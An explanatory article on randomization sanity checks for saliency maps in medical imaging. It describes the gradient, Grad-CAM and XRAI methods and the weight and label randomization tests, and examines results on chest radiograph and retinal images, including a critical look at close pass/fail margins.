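# Randomization Sanity Checks of Saliency Maps in Medical Imaging

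## What is a saliency map, and what does a randomization test ask of it?

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each pixel or region in an image by its importance to a neural network's prediction. In medical imaging, software usually lays the map in colour over the scan to indicate which regions drove the diagnosis. Saliency maps are the most common kind of explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists. Randomization tests check whether the heatmap changes when an experimenter destroys what the network learned, either by scrambling its weights or by retraining it on scrambled diagnoses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced both tests, mostly on photographs and handwritten digits, and radiology researchers soon adopted them.

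*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical source of such overlays, a network that takes a frontal chest radiograph and returns the probability of pneumonia with a heatmap of the areas most indicative of it. One example patient had pneumonia in several places, and the heatmap highlighted the left lower and right upper lobes, where the disease was. The paper tested the network's diagnoses on 420 films labelled by four radiologists. The network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, against an average of 0.387 for the radiologists. The paper did not test the heatmaps in this way, and showed only a few examples with a radiologist's captions.

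Radiology studies normally explained a network's output without formally measuring the quality of the explanation. The 2026 review cites a count of 490 radiology studies from January 2016 to January 2021 that used end-to-end deep learning. Of these, 179 offered some explanation, and only one formally measured its quality.

### How a network turns pixels into a score

A digital radiograph is a grid of brightness values, 224 by 224 in CheXNet's case. A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the local pattern matches the filter. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and filters in later layers to larger structures. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. CheXNet averages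 each of the last feature maps to get one number per map, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score for pneumonia. A final function converts this score into a probability.

The filter values and the final multipliers together make up the network's weights. Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers, of what size, in what order), but training sets the weights. CheXNet started with weights from an earlier training run on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training then adjusted them on 98,637 chest films to bring the outputs closer to labels that software had extracted from the radiology reports. Whatever the network learned about pneumonia is therefore in its weights. Randomization tests rely on the fact that a second network with the same architecture but random weights has learned nothing.

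### How the methods compute their maps

Eight methods make up the set that Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested on chest radiographs. The simplest is the gradient. For an image $x$ and the network's score $S_c$ for diagnosis $c$, the map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each pixel's value is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network, from the score to the image, gives the values for all pixels. They can be positive or negative. Many displays show only the absolute values, a choice that matters when researchers compare two maps.

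Gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the gradient at a pixel can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a human. They made many copies of an image, added random noise to each, and averaged the resulting maps. Judged by eye, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's brightness range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

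Gradients can also be misleading because of saturation. Once the score is near its maximum, making a patch of lung slightly denser barely changes it, so the gradient there can be close to zero even though the patch was decisive for the score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by gradually fading in the real image from an empty baseline, usually a black image, and adding up the gradients at each step.

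Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, did not carry the backward pass down to the pixels at all. They stopped at the last convolutional layer, on the argument that its feature maps are the most abstract ones that still keep a position in the image. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of that layer, $Z$ for the number of positions in it, and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map an importance weight, the average gradient over all its positions:

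$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps in proportion to those weights and discards the negative part, which more likely belongs to other classes:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is coarse. In the networks that Arun and colleagues used, the last layer has only 10 by 10 positions, and software stretches this grid to the size of the radiograph, which produces the soft blobs seen in published figures. CheXNet's overlay came from an earlier method, class activation mapping, which uses the final layer's multipliers directly in place of $\alpha_k^c$. That method therefore works only for networks with that particular final step.

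The other six methods build on these ideas:

| Method | How it computes the map | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image | Less speckle |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradients between a baseline image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Credit for features whose gradient has flattened out |
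| Smooth Integrated Gradients | Averages Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies of the image | Less speckle |
| Guided Backpropagation | Runs the gradient calculation but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Sharp detail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map | Sharp detail within the region that Grad-CAM marks |
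| XRAI | Cuts the image into overlapping regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients total per unit of area | Whole regions in place of scattered pixels |

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) segments each image at six scales so that the result does not depend on a single segmentation. It also describes a blind spot in Integrated Gradients. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from a baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline even if the network relies on it. Air is dark on a chest film, so the blind spot could matter for a collapsed lung, where the sign of disease is air in the wrong place. XRAI therefore runs Integrated Gradients against both a black and a white baseline.

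These methods define importance differently, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A clinician who sees one overlay is seeing the output of one method among many, and needs a way to check whether that method is any good.

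### The two tests

The model randomization test works on a network that has finished training:

1. Compute the heatmap for a test image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights with random values and leave the architecture alone.
3. Compute the heatmap for the same image again.
4. Measure how alike the two heatmaps are, and repeat over many images.

The test randomizes the network's weights because they hold what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient explanation is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change to the weights changes the explanation. A heatmap for a large network should also change when the network's weights change. If it stays the same after randomization has erased everything the network learned, it cannot be an explanation of that learning.

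Experimenters can randomize all the weights at once, but most prefer cascading randomization. They randomize the layers in order from output to input and generate a new heatmap after each step. For Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact, to find out which layers a map depends on. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists the reverse order, from input to output.

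The label randomization test leaves the weights alone and corrupts the training data:

1. Train one network on the images with their true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the training images and train a second network of the same architecture on the result.
3. Compute heatmaps from both networks for the same test images.
4. Measure how alike they are.

Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A large network can do this by memorising individual images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones because the shuffled labels contain no pattern to generalise from. Unlike the random network in the other test, this one has fitted its weights to real images in a full training run, but without the link between image and label. As a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues say that a heatmap that stays the same when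 diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random explains nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. This test requires an extra training run for every network, whereas scrambling weights takes seconds.

### When two heatmaps count as alike

Both tests end by comparing two images, and the comparison can be scored in several ways. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares their brightness, contrast and structure. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 when they share no structure. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the pixels when each map's pixels are ranked by importance. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Researchers compute it with or without the signs of the pixel values.

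Adebayo and colleagues checked their scores by comparing real gradient maps with pure noise, and got values within a few thousandths of zero on every measure. Zero is a strict standard for radiographs because all chest films have roughly the same layout, and a method that produces soft blobs will produce similar ones for unrelated patients. Arun and colleagues therefore set a degradation threshold for each method, equal to the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of its heatmaps for different images. A method passes if full randomization lowers the SSIM between its original and new heatmaps below that threshold. For XRAI on one of their two datasets, the threshold was 0.631, where identical maps would score 1.

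Measures of similarity between saliency maps can contradict each other. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized all the weights of a network for retinal scans and compared its built-in heatmaps before and after. Cosine similarity, which treats each map as one long list of numbers, was 0.963, which suggests the map had hardly changed. But the most important tenth of the image in one map overlapped with that in the other by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

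### What Adebayo and colleagues found

In the 2018 experiments, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients fell in between. As randomization moved down through Inception v3, the signs of its pixel values scrambled almost at once, and the signed rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Although Grad-CAM passed, its maps stayed as similar to the originals as those of the two failed methods when measured by SSIM alone.

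The label test, run only on small images of handwritten digits and clothing, gave similar results. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence in a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" includes one medical example, in an appendix. It uses a hand radiograph from a Radiological Society of North America competition to predict a child's age in months. The researchers trained an Inception v4 network on these radiographs, computed a Guided Backpropagation map for one of them, then randomized all the network's weights and computed the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable. This is weak evidence, since it rests on a single radiograph judged by eye with no similarity score, and the network predicted age, whereas most medical networks predict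 disease. The result is still awkward for anyone who has shown such a map to a clinician, because the fine outlines that made it look convincing did not depend on training.

The outlines in these heatmaps come mostly from the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared several heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training, and found a striking resemblance. They then analyzed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. Flat areas of the image all share one pattern of activity, so they receive the same value. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" something similar happens in deep networks. A theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel from the same year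 concluded that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. In Integrated Gradients, the image enters through the multiplication at the end of the formula, so with a random linear model the method returns a noisy copy of the image.

Newer methods can have the same problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16, an older classifier of photographs, and found that maps from a recent method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

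### What a failure rules out, and what a pass leaves open

A saliency method fails the test if it produces the same heatmap for the trained network and the random one. Nothing in that heatmap can come from training, so it is no evidence of why the network classified an X-ray as pneumonia. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map might still reveal something about the architecture, but that would not help with diagnosis, for which the architecture alone is not enough.

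However, the result of a randomization test depends on how the maps are compared. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading test but omits SSIM, on the grounds that structure from the input survives randomization and can keep similarity scores misleadingly high. The result also depends on the network and images tested. Guided Backpropagation, the clearest failure of 2018, passed on both of Arun and colleagues' chest radiograph datasets by falling below the degradation threshold, while XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues had reported as passing, stayed above the threshold and failed on both.

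Passing the model randomization test is necessary but not sufficient for a heatmap to be trustworthy. A program that fed the network's weights into a random number generator and printed the output as a heatmap would pass with a near-perfect score, because changing the weights would change the picture completely, yet its maps would be noise. A pass establishes that the map depends on the weights somehow, but not that the bright regions are the ones the network used or that they have anything to do with the disease.

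Whether a heatmap falls on the disease is a separate question, called localization, and the usual score for it is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Pixels above a chosen cut-off count as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's outline of the abnormality, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the highlighted pixels cover. AUPRC summarises the two over all cut-offs, with 1 as a perfect score. Arun and colleagues preferred it to the more familiar ROC curve because an abnormality fills a small part of an image, so the many correctly unmarked pixels would inflate any map's ROC score.

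A saliency map is faithful if the regions it highlights influenced the model's output. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their heatmap score, most important first, and records how fast the predicted probability falls. An insertion test restores pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early under deletion and rise early under insertion. Kapishnikov and colleagues used a version of insertion that starts with a fully blurred image and sharpens the most important regions first, tracking the network's accuracy as the detail returns.

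## What happened to chest radiograph heatmaps when the network's weights were randomized?

The only medical example in the 2018 experiments was one hand radiograph. Arun and colleagues ran the model randomization test on eight saliency methods, using two public collections of chest radiographs. The team, mostly from Massachusetts General Hospital, included Julius Adebayo, lead author of the 2018 paper. Their study, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021), appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The scores below come from the preprint and its supplement.

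Five of the eight methods failed on radiographs of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that collapses the lung), and two failed on radiographs of pneumonia. Some of these results are clear, but three of the pneumothorax results were decided by very small margins.

### The films and the network

The pneumothorax films come from a competition run by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and the American College of Radiology (SIIM-ACR), and the pneumonia films come from one run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The RSNA collection also includes films that show neither pneumonia nor a normal chest. Arun's group removed these, which probably made the diagnosis easier, since a network is more likely to confuse pneumonia with another disease than with a healthy lung.

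| | Pneumothorax (SIIM-ACR) | Pneumonia (RSNA) |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 10,675 | 14,863 |
| Training films (with the disease) | 8,646 (1,931) | 12,039 (4,870) |
| Test films (with the disease) | 1,068 (246) | 1,486 (601) |
| Expert marking | Outline, pixel by pixel | Rectangular box |
| AUC of the trained network | 0.889 | 0.936 |

AUC is the probability that the network scores a random radiograph with the disease higher than a random one without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

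The network was Inception v3, the architecture Adebayo and colleagues had used on photographs. The researchers started with ImageNet weights, replaced the final layer and trained one version for each disease. Training ran for at most 20 passes through the data and stopped early if the AUC on a separate validation set had not improved for four passes. Every training batch had equal numbers of films with and without the disease.

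They then ran the cascade, drawing the random values from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve without its tails). By the end, both networks had an AUC of 0.5, so they retained nothing useful for diagnosis.

### How the degradation threshold works

The comparison used SSIM. Software usually calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results. For a window $a$ in one heatmap and the matching window $b$ in the other,

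$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean value in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that keep the denominator above zero. Two blank windows score close to 1, because only the constants remain. Two windows of unrelated speckle score close to 0, because their covariance is near zero while their variances are not. Heatmaps with large empty areas will therefore look alike on this score even if they belong to different patients.

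Arun and colleagues allowed for this with the degradation threshold, which they calculated separately for each method and dataset. If $M(x;\theta)$ is the heatmap for film $x$ from a network with weights $\theta$, the threshold over 50 random pairs of films $(i,j)$ is

$$T=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{(i,j)}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(M(x_i;\theta),\,M(x_j;\theta)\big)$$

and the score after randomization, averaged over $N$ films, is

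$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(M(x_i;\theta),\,M(x_i;\theta_{\text{random}})\big)$$

A method passes if the similarity between a patient's heatmaps before and after randomization ($R$) is lower than the similarity between different patients' heatmaps ($T$). Grad-CAM passed on pneumonia films, with an $R$ of 0.369 and a $T$ of 0.542.

Heatmaps of two different patients share only what the method produces for any chest film, so their similarity serves as a baseline. If a randomized network's heatmap resembles the original for the same film more than this baseline, the extra similarity cannot come from the learned weights, which are gone, so it probably comes from the film itself. The 2018 experiments had found this failure in methods that partly copy the image.

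One weakness of the rule is that it favours methods whose heatmaps look much the same for every patient. These methods have a high threshold, which makes it easier for them to pass.

The researchers also kept the signs of the heatmap values, so a region that switches from evidence for the disease to evidence against it counts as a change. This gives a method more ways to pass, so the failures below were not caused by discarding the signs.

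### The scores

The table gives the average SSIM between original and fully randomized heatmaps, next to the threshold.

| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM | Threshold | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.173 | 0.200 | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | Fail | 0.253 | 0.315 | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.230 | 0.212 | Fail |
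| Smooth Integrated Gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | Fail | 0.324 | 0.600 | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | Pass | 0.369 | 0.542 | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | Fail | 0.723 | 0.646 | Fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | Pass | 0.234 | 0.299 | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | Pass | 0.494 | 0.564 | Pass |

XRAI is the clearest failure. Its heatmaps from a random network had an SSIM of 0.814 with the originals on pneumothorax and 0.723 on pneumonia. It is also the only method that would fail on both datasets with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which the same study used as a baseline in its repeatability tests. This is probably because XRAI draws its regions from the radiograph alone, so their boundaries stay the same when the weights change. More generally, Arun and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity of some methods to image details such as contrast and sharpness, which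 affect their heatmaps more than the trained weights do.

Guided Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by the widest margin, 0.218, but mostly because its threshold was high. Its SSIM after randomization was 0.409, close to Grad-CAM's 0.430 and above Guided Backpropagation's 0.355, but its threshold was 0.627, against 0.435 and 0.359 for those two methods. Multiplying the other two heatmaps together probably leaves much of the combined heatmap near zero, so two patients' heatmaps look alike even before the weights are randomized.

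Whether SmoothGrad passed depended on the dataset, even with the same architecture. Its thresholds for the two diseases were almost identical, at 0.314 and 0.315, but its SSIM after randomization was 0.565 on pneumothorax, a clear failure, and 0.253 on pneumonia, a pass. The plain gradient and Smooth Integrated Gradients also failed on pneumothorax and passed on pneumonia. The preprint does not explain why the results differed.

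Smoothing raised the SSIM in every case because it removes the speckle that makes two unrelated heatmaps score near zero. On pneumothorax, the SSIM rose from 0.250 with gradient to 0.565 with SmoothGrad, and on pneumonia it rose from 0.173 to 0.253. Smooth Integrated Gradients also scored higher than Integrated Gradients on both datasets.

The study also compared how well heatmaps from the trained and random networks overlapped with the marked disease. On both datasets, XRAI's heatmaps overlapped significantly better when the network was trained. Training therefore moves XRAI's heatmaps towards the disease, though their overall structure stays mostly similar. The preprint's description of XRAI as showing "invariance to the trained model parameters" is too strong, because invariant heatmaps would have overlapped equally well in both conditions.

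By contrast, SmoothGrad and Smooth Integrated Gradients passed the SSIM test on pneumonia, meaning their heatmaps changed when the weights were randomized. But the random network's heatmaps overlapped better with the disease than the trained network's did.

### The close calls

Three of the pneumothorax results are very close to the threshold for passing. The gradient failed by 0.011, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.004. The supplement gives a spread for each score, presumably a standard deviation, of 0.046 for the gradient, 0.106 for Grad-CAM and 0.076 for Guided Backpropagation. For the two methods that passed, the spread is about twenty times the margin.

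An average is more stable than the individual values behind it, so the spread alone does not settle whether the margins are meaningful. The threshold is an average over 50 pairs, and its standard error is roughly the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{50}$:

| Method (pneumothorax) | SSIM minus threshold | Reported spread | Approximate standard error of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.011 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
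| Grad-CAM | −0.005 | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.004 | 0.076 | 0.011 |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients | +0.066 | 0.134 | 0.019 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.067 | 0.043 | 0.006 |

Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation passed by about a third of a standard error, so a different draw of 50 pairs could easily have made either one fail. The gradient failed by a little under two standard errors, which is somewhat more certain, but that result could also have gone the other way. The two Integrated Gradients results are much less likely to change. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the score after randomization, and a new set of random weights could shift that score too. If the reported spreads are standard errors, all of these results are even less certain.

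For each of the eight methods, the preprint's table lists the same spread for the randomized score and the threshold in the pneumothorax columns. Two separate measurements would not agree to three decimal places eight times, so this is almost certainly a copying error, and it is unclear from the table which column has the right spreads. The spreads in the pneumonia columns differ.

Arun and colleagues ran significance tests on their localization and repeatability scores but list none for the degradation threshold. A method passed or failed according to which of two averages was larger, so the finding that five of eight methods failed is less precise than it sounds. On pneumothorax, four methods failed by a reasonable margin, one passed by a wide margin, and three were too close to the threshold to judge.

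The pneumonia results are firmer by the same calculation. Integrated Gradients had the smallest margin, failing by 0.018 with a threshold spread of 0.036, or a standard error of about 0.005. Grad-CAM passed by 0.173, so the evidence that it responds to the weights comes much more from the pneumonia films than from the pneumothorax films.

### Why Guided Backpropagation's pass is weak

Guided Backpropagation passed on both datasets, but only at the last step of the cascade, when the layers nearest the image were randomized. Until then, its SSIM stayed above the threshold and its heatmaps remained much like the originals, even though the network could no longer make a meaningful diagnosis. The final layer, which turns the network's features into a diagnosis, had been random since the first step.

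Arun and colleagues explain this with a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which attributed the method's partial copying of the image to two causes. First, each unit in a convolutional network connects only to a small neighbourhood of the layer below, so the signal passed backward stays close to the part of the radiograph that produced it. Second, the method sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Together these make the heatmap easier for a person to read but less sensitive to which class the network predicted.

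The late drop in SSIM would fit heatmaps that mostly copy local structure from the radiograph. If they do, randomizing the upper layers should change them little, and they should change most when the filters that first detect that structure are randomized. Randomizing only the earliest layers could test this. Adebayo and colleagues randomized single layers in their experiments on photographs, but the chest study used only cascading randomization.

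Guided Backpropagation passed the randomization check, but its heatmaps overlapped with pneumonia no better when the network was trained than when its weights were random ($p = 0.6$), which is another reason for doubt. For pneumothorax, the trained network's heatmaps did overlap better.

### Why Grad-CAM responds to the weights

Arun and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM is highly sensitive to the weights because it uses both a forward pass through the network and a gradient carried back to a layer of feature maps.

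The Grad-CAM formula makes the argument more concrete. The layers up to that one determine the feature maps $A^k$, and the layers after it determine the importance weights $\alpha_k^c$. Like CheXNet, Inception v3 normally averages each of its last feature maps over all $Z$ positions and multiplies the averages by the final layer's weights $w_k^c$. Leaving out a constant, the score is

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

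and the importance weights come out as

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The first step of the cascade randomizes only the final layer, but this replaces every importance weight, so the heatmap becomes a random mixture of the same feature maps. Later steps replace the feature maps too.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient also passes through every layer's weights, and it failed on pneumothorax. Grad-CAM's coarseness probably matters as well. Its 10 by 10 grid cannot reproduce the fine edges of a radiograph, so it is less able to copy the image. A change in one grid cell also alters a large patch of the enlarged heatmap. The preprint mentions this second effect, but only as a possible influence on repeatability.

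### The group's earlier test

The weight test in the journal article was the group's second. The first appeared in a short conference paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020). The group used Adebayo's code to run cascading randomization on the RSNA pneumonia radiographs, testing five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Smooth Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI) on an Inception v3 network with an AUC of 0.98.

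They measured the Spearman rank correlation between the original and randomized heatmaps, and the Dice score between the heatmap and the expert's box. The Dice score is twice the area the two share, divided by the sum of their areas, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They tracked both scores down the layers to see how far each dropped. They did not use SSIM or a degradation threshold.

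Only Grad-CAM's heatmaps degraded substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Those from the gradient method, Smooth Integrated Gradients and XRAI did not degrade significantly, which the paper calls "an undesirable invariance".

On pneumonia films, the two studies agree about Grad-CAM and XRAI but disagree about the other methods. In the 2020 study, gradient and Smooth Integrated Gradients heatmaps barely changed when the weights were randomized. Both methods passed in the later study, which used the same architecture and films from the same collection. The later study used different measures, a different pass rule and a different trained network, which had an AUC of 0.936.

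The 2020 results are harder to interpret because the paper shows them as curves and sets no numerical threshold for passing. The Dice score is also an awkward measure of sensitivity to weights. If a heatmap overlapped little with the pneumonia before randomization, its Dice score can stay about the same even if the heatmap changes completely. Rank correlation does not have this problem, and Grad-CAM stood out by that measure too.

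### Pretraining and transformers

Both of Arun's studies tested randomization on one convolutional architecture. The journal study also trained DenseNet-121, but only to check whether different architectures gave similar heatmaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks on 4,369 chest radiographs from a COVID-19 collection, 12,047 from a pneumothorax collection, and a set of pet photographs.

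Nine of the networks were convolutional and two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. The networks had between 6.9 million and 302.8 million parameters. The researchers trained each one three times with different random seeds and applied five explanation methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM normally uses the final convolutional layer, which transformers lack, so the researchers instead took values from a layer in the last transformer block and arranged them into a grid.

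Pretraining, in which a network first learns from another large image collection, typically made the heatmaps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently bring them closer to the regions that experts had marked. Sensitivity to weights therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, so a saliency method that passes the randomization check on one network might do worse on another with the same architecture but different training.

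Cedro and Chlebus trained ResNet-50 both from scratch and from ImageNet weights, and DenseNet-121 both from scratch and from weights learned on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs. For these two architectures, heatmaps can therefore be compared directly with and without pretraining. Both transformers had been pretrained on more than 14 million photographs, with no version trained from scratch for comparison. If their heatmaps differ from those of a convolutional network trained from scratch, the cause could be either the architecture or the pretraining.

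Pretraining also complicates the earlier results, because the Inception v3 networks in the 2021 study started from ImageNet weights. Full randomization erased what they had learned from both chest films and photographs, including general-purpose filters for edges and textures. Losing what they had learned from photographs could be enough to change a heatmap. Grad-CAM passed the test on pneumonia films, which is good evidence that its heatmaps depend on training of some kind, but doesn't show that they depend on the training that dealt with pneumonia.

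## What happened when the diagnostic labels were randomized?

The label randomization test is more specific than the weight test, because it removes only the link between image and diagnosis. A network trained on scrambled labels may develop good filters for ribs, lung edges and dense patches, but it cannot learn which of these features indicate disease.

Suppose a network trained on scrambled labels and one trained on the true diagnoses both produce heatmaps with a bright patch over the same pneumonia. The network trained on scrambled labels never learned to recognize pneumonia, so the patch in its heatmap reflects the image itself, where infected lung appears white. The same could be true of the network trained on true diagnoses, so the overlap between its heatmap and the disease is not evidence that it learned to recognize pneumonia.

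A faithful saliency method could produce similar heatmaps for networks trained on real and randomized labels. A network that memorizes individual films might use a conspicuous lesion to tell them apart, and a faithful heatmap would then mark the lesion. Even then, a clinician could not take a bright patch on the lesion as a sign that the network had learned the disease.

### What the test needs

The test works only if the network fits the scrambled labels. Otherwise it compares a trained network with a half-trained one. Na and Ahn (2026), in *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, show how to check this, using knee radiographs and six types of fracture. After 25 passes through the data, their ResNet-50 network reproduced 99.6 per cent of the scrambled training labels, almost the same as with the true labels. On new patients, its balanced accuracy (the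 average over the six types) was 0.172, compared with 0.167 for guessing. Na and Ahn did this to check their classifier for leaks between training and test data, and did not compare heatmaps from the two networks.

Many researchers stop training when performance on a separate validation set no longer improves. Training on scrambled labels teaches the network nothing that would improve this performance, so the rule can end training long before the network has memorised the labels.

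The effect of randomizing labels also depends on how many are flipped. In a task with two equally common classes, if each label flips with probability $q$, the correlation between old and new labels is $1-2q$. The correlation is 0.8 when a tenth of the labels are flipped and zero when half are. Flipping every label only swaps the names of the two classes, so the network can learn the disease as well as before.

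Pretraining also complicates the label test. If both networks start from ImageNet weights, they share general-purpose filters that may survive training on either set of labels and make the heatmaps similar. Full weight randomization erases those filters, so a method that passes the weight test can still fail the label test.

Retraining alone also changes heatmaps. For their 2020 conference paper, Arun and colleagues independently trained two Inception v3 networks on the pneumonia films with the true labels, and the heatmaps differed considerably. A drop in similarity after label scrambling could therefore come partly from retraining. A control for this is to train another network on the true labels and measure how much its heatmaps differ from the original network's.

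*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, calls the label test extremely time-consuming, because a network takes a long time to fit random labels and needs its own training settings. The weight test takes less computation, but *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* still applied it to only four chest radiographs per network, citing the computation involved. The 2021 journal study by Arun's group used four criteria (localization, sensitivity to weights, repeatability and reproducibility) but did not include a label test.

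### Chest radiographs

In their 2020 conference paper, Arun and colleagues randomly flipped the labels of the RSNA pneumonia X-rays, retrained the network, and used the Dice score to compare how well the heatmaps overlapped with the experts' boxes before and after retraining.

After the network had trained on flipped labels, Grad-CAM's overlap with the pneumonia fell, but the overlap for the gradient, Smooth Integrated Gradients and XRAI did not fall significantly. The paper tested a fifth method, SmoothGrad, but leaves it out when stating this result.

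The Dice score partly suits this test because it directly measures whether the heatmap still falls on the disease. But as in the group's weight test, a low score can stay low even if the heatmap changes completely.

The paper also shows the Dice differences only in a plot, and does not report what share of the labels was flipped or how well the retrained network fitted them. If the network kept some of the original signal, or barely moved from its starting weights, the three failures would be less serious than they look. Grad-CAM's pass is also less convincing because its heatmaps varied even between networks trained on the true labels. The result is preliminary, since it comes from one disease and one architecture.

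### Photographs of the retina

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. They had 739 photographs of the back of the eye and trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures, all starting from ImageNet weights. For the label test, they changed half of the training labels and retrained all 20 networks.

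The researchers compared heatmaps by region rather than pixel by pixel. They used the six sectors into which ophthalmologists divide the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and added the background as a seventh region. For each heatmap, they kept the pixels above 75 per cent of its maximum and calculated the share that fell in each region. The 148 test images gave 1,036 values per network, which they compared by rank correlation.

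All nine saliency methods passed the weight test, with correlations between about -0.25 and 0.25, but Guided Backpropagation and Score-CAM failed the label test. Their median correlations were close to or above 0.50 on the ResNet50 and Xception architectures, and Guided Backpropagation reached 0.75 in some cases. (Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM, but weights each feature map by the network's score for the image masked with that map.) Sigut and colleagues dropped the two methods that failed from the rest of the study.

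Shared pretraining could explain why these methods passed one test and failed the other. The original networks were trained at a very low learning rate on randomly rotated, shifted and zoomed images, both of which make memorisation harder. If the retrained networks used the same settings, they may have stayed close to their ImageNet weights. Training accuracy on the scrambled labels would show whether the networks had memorised them, but the account of the test doesn't include it.

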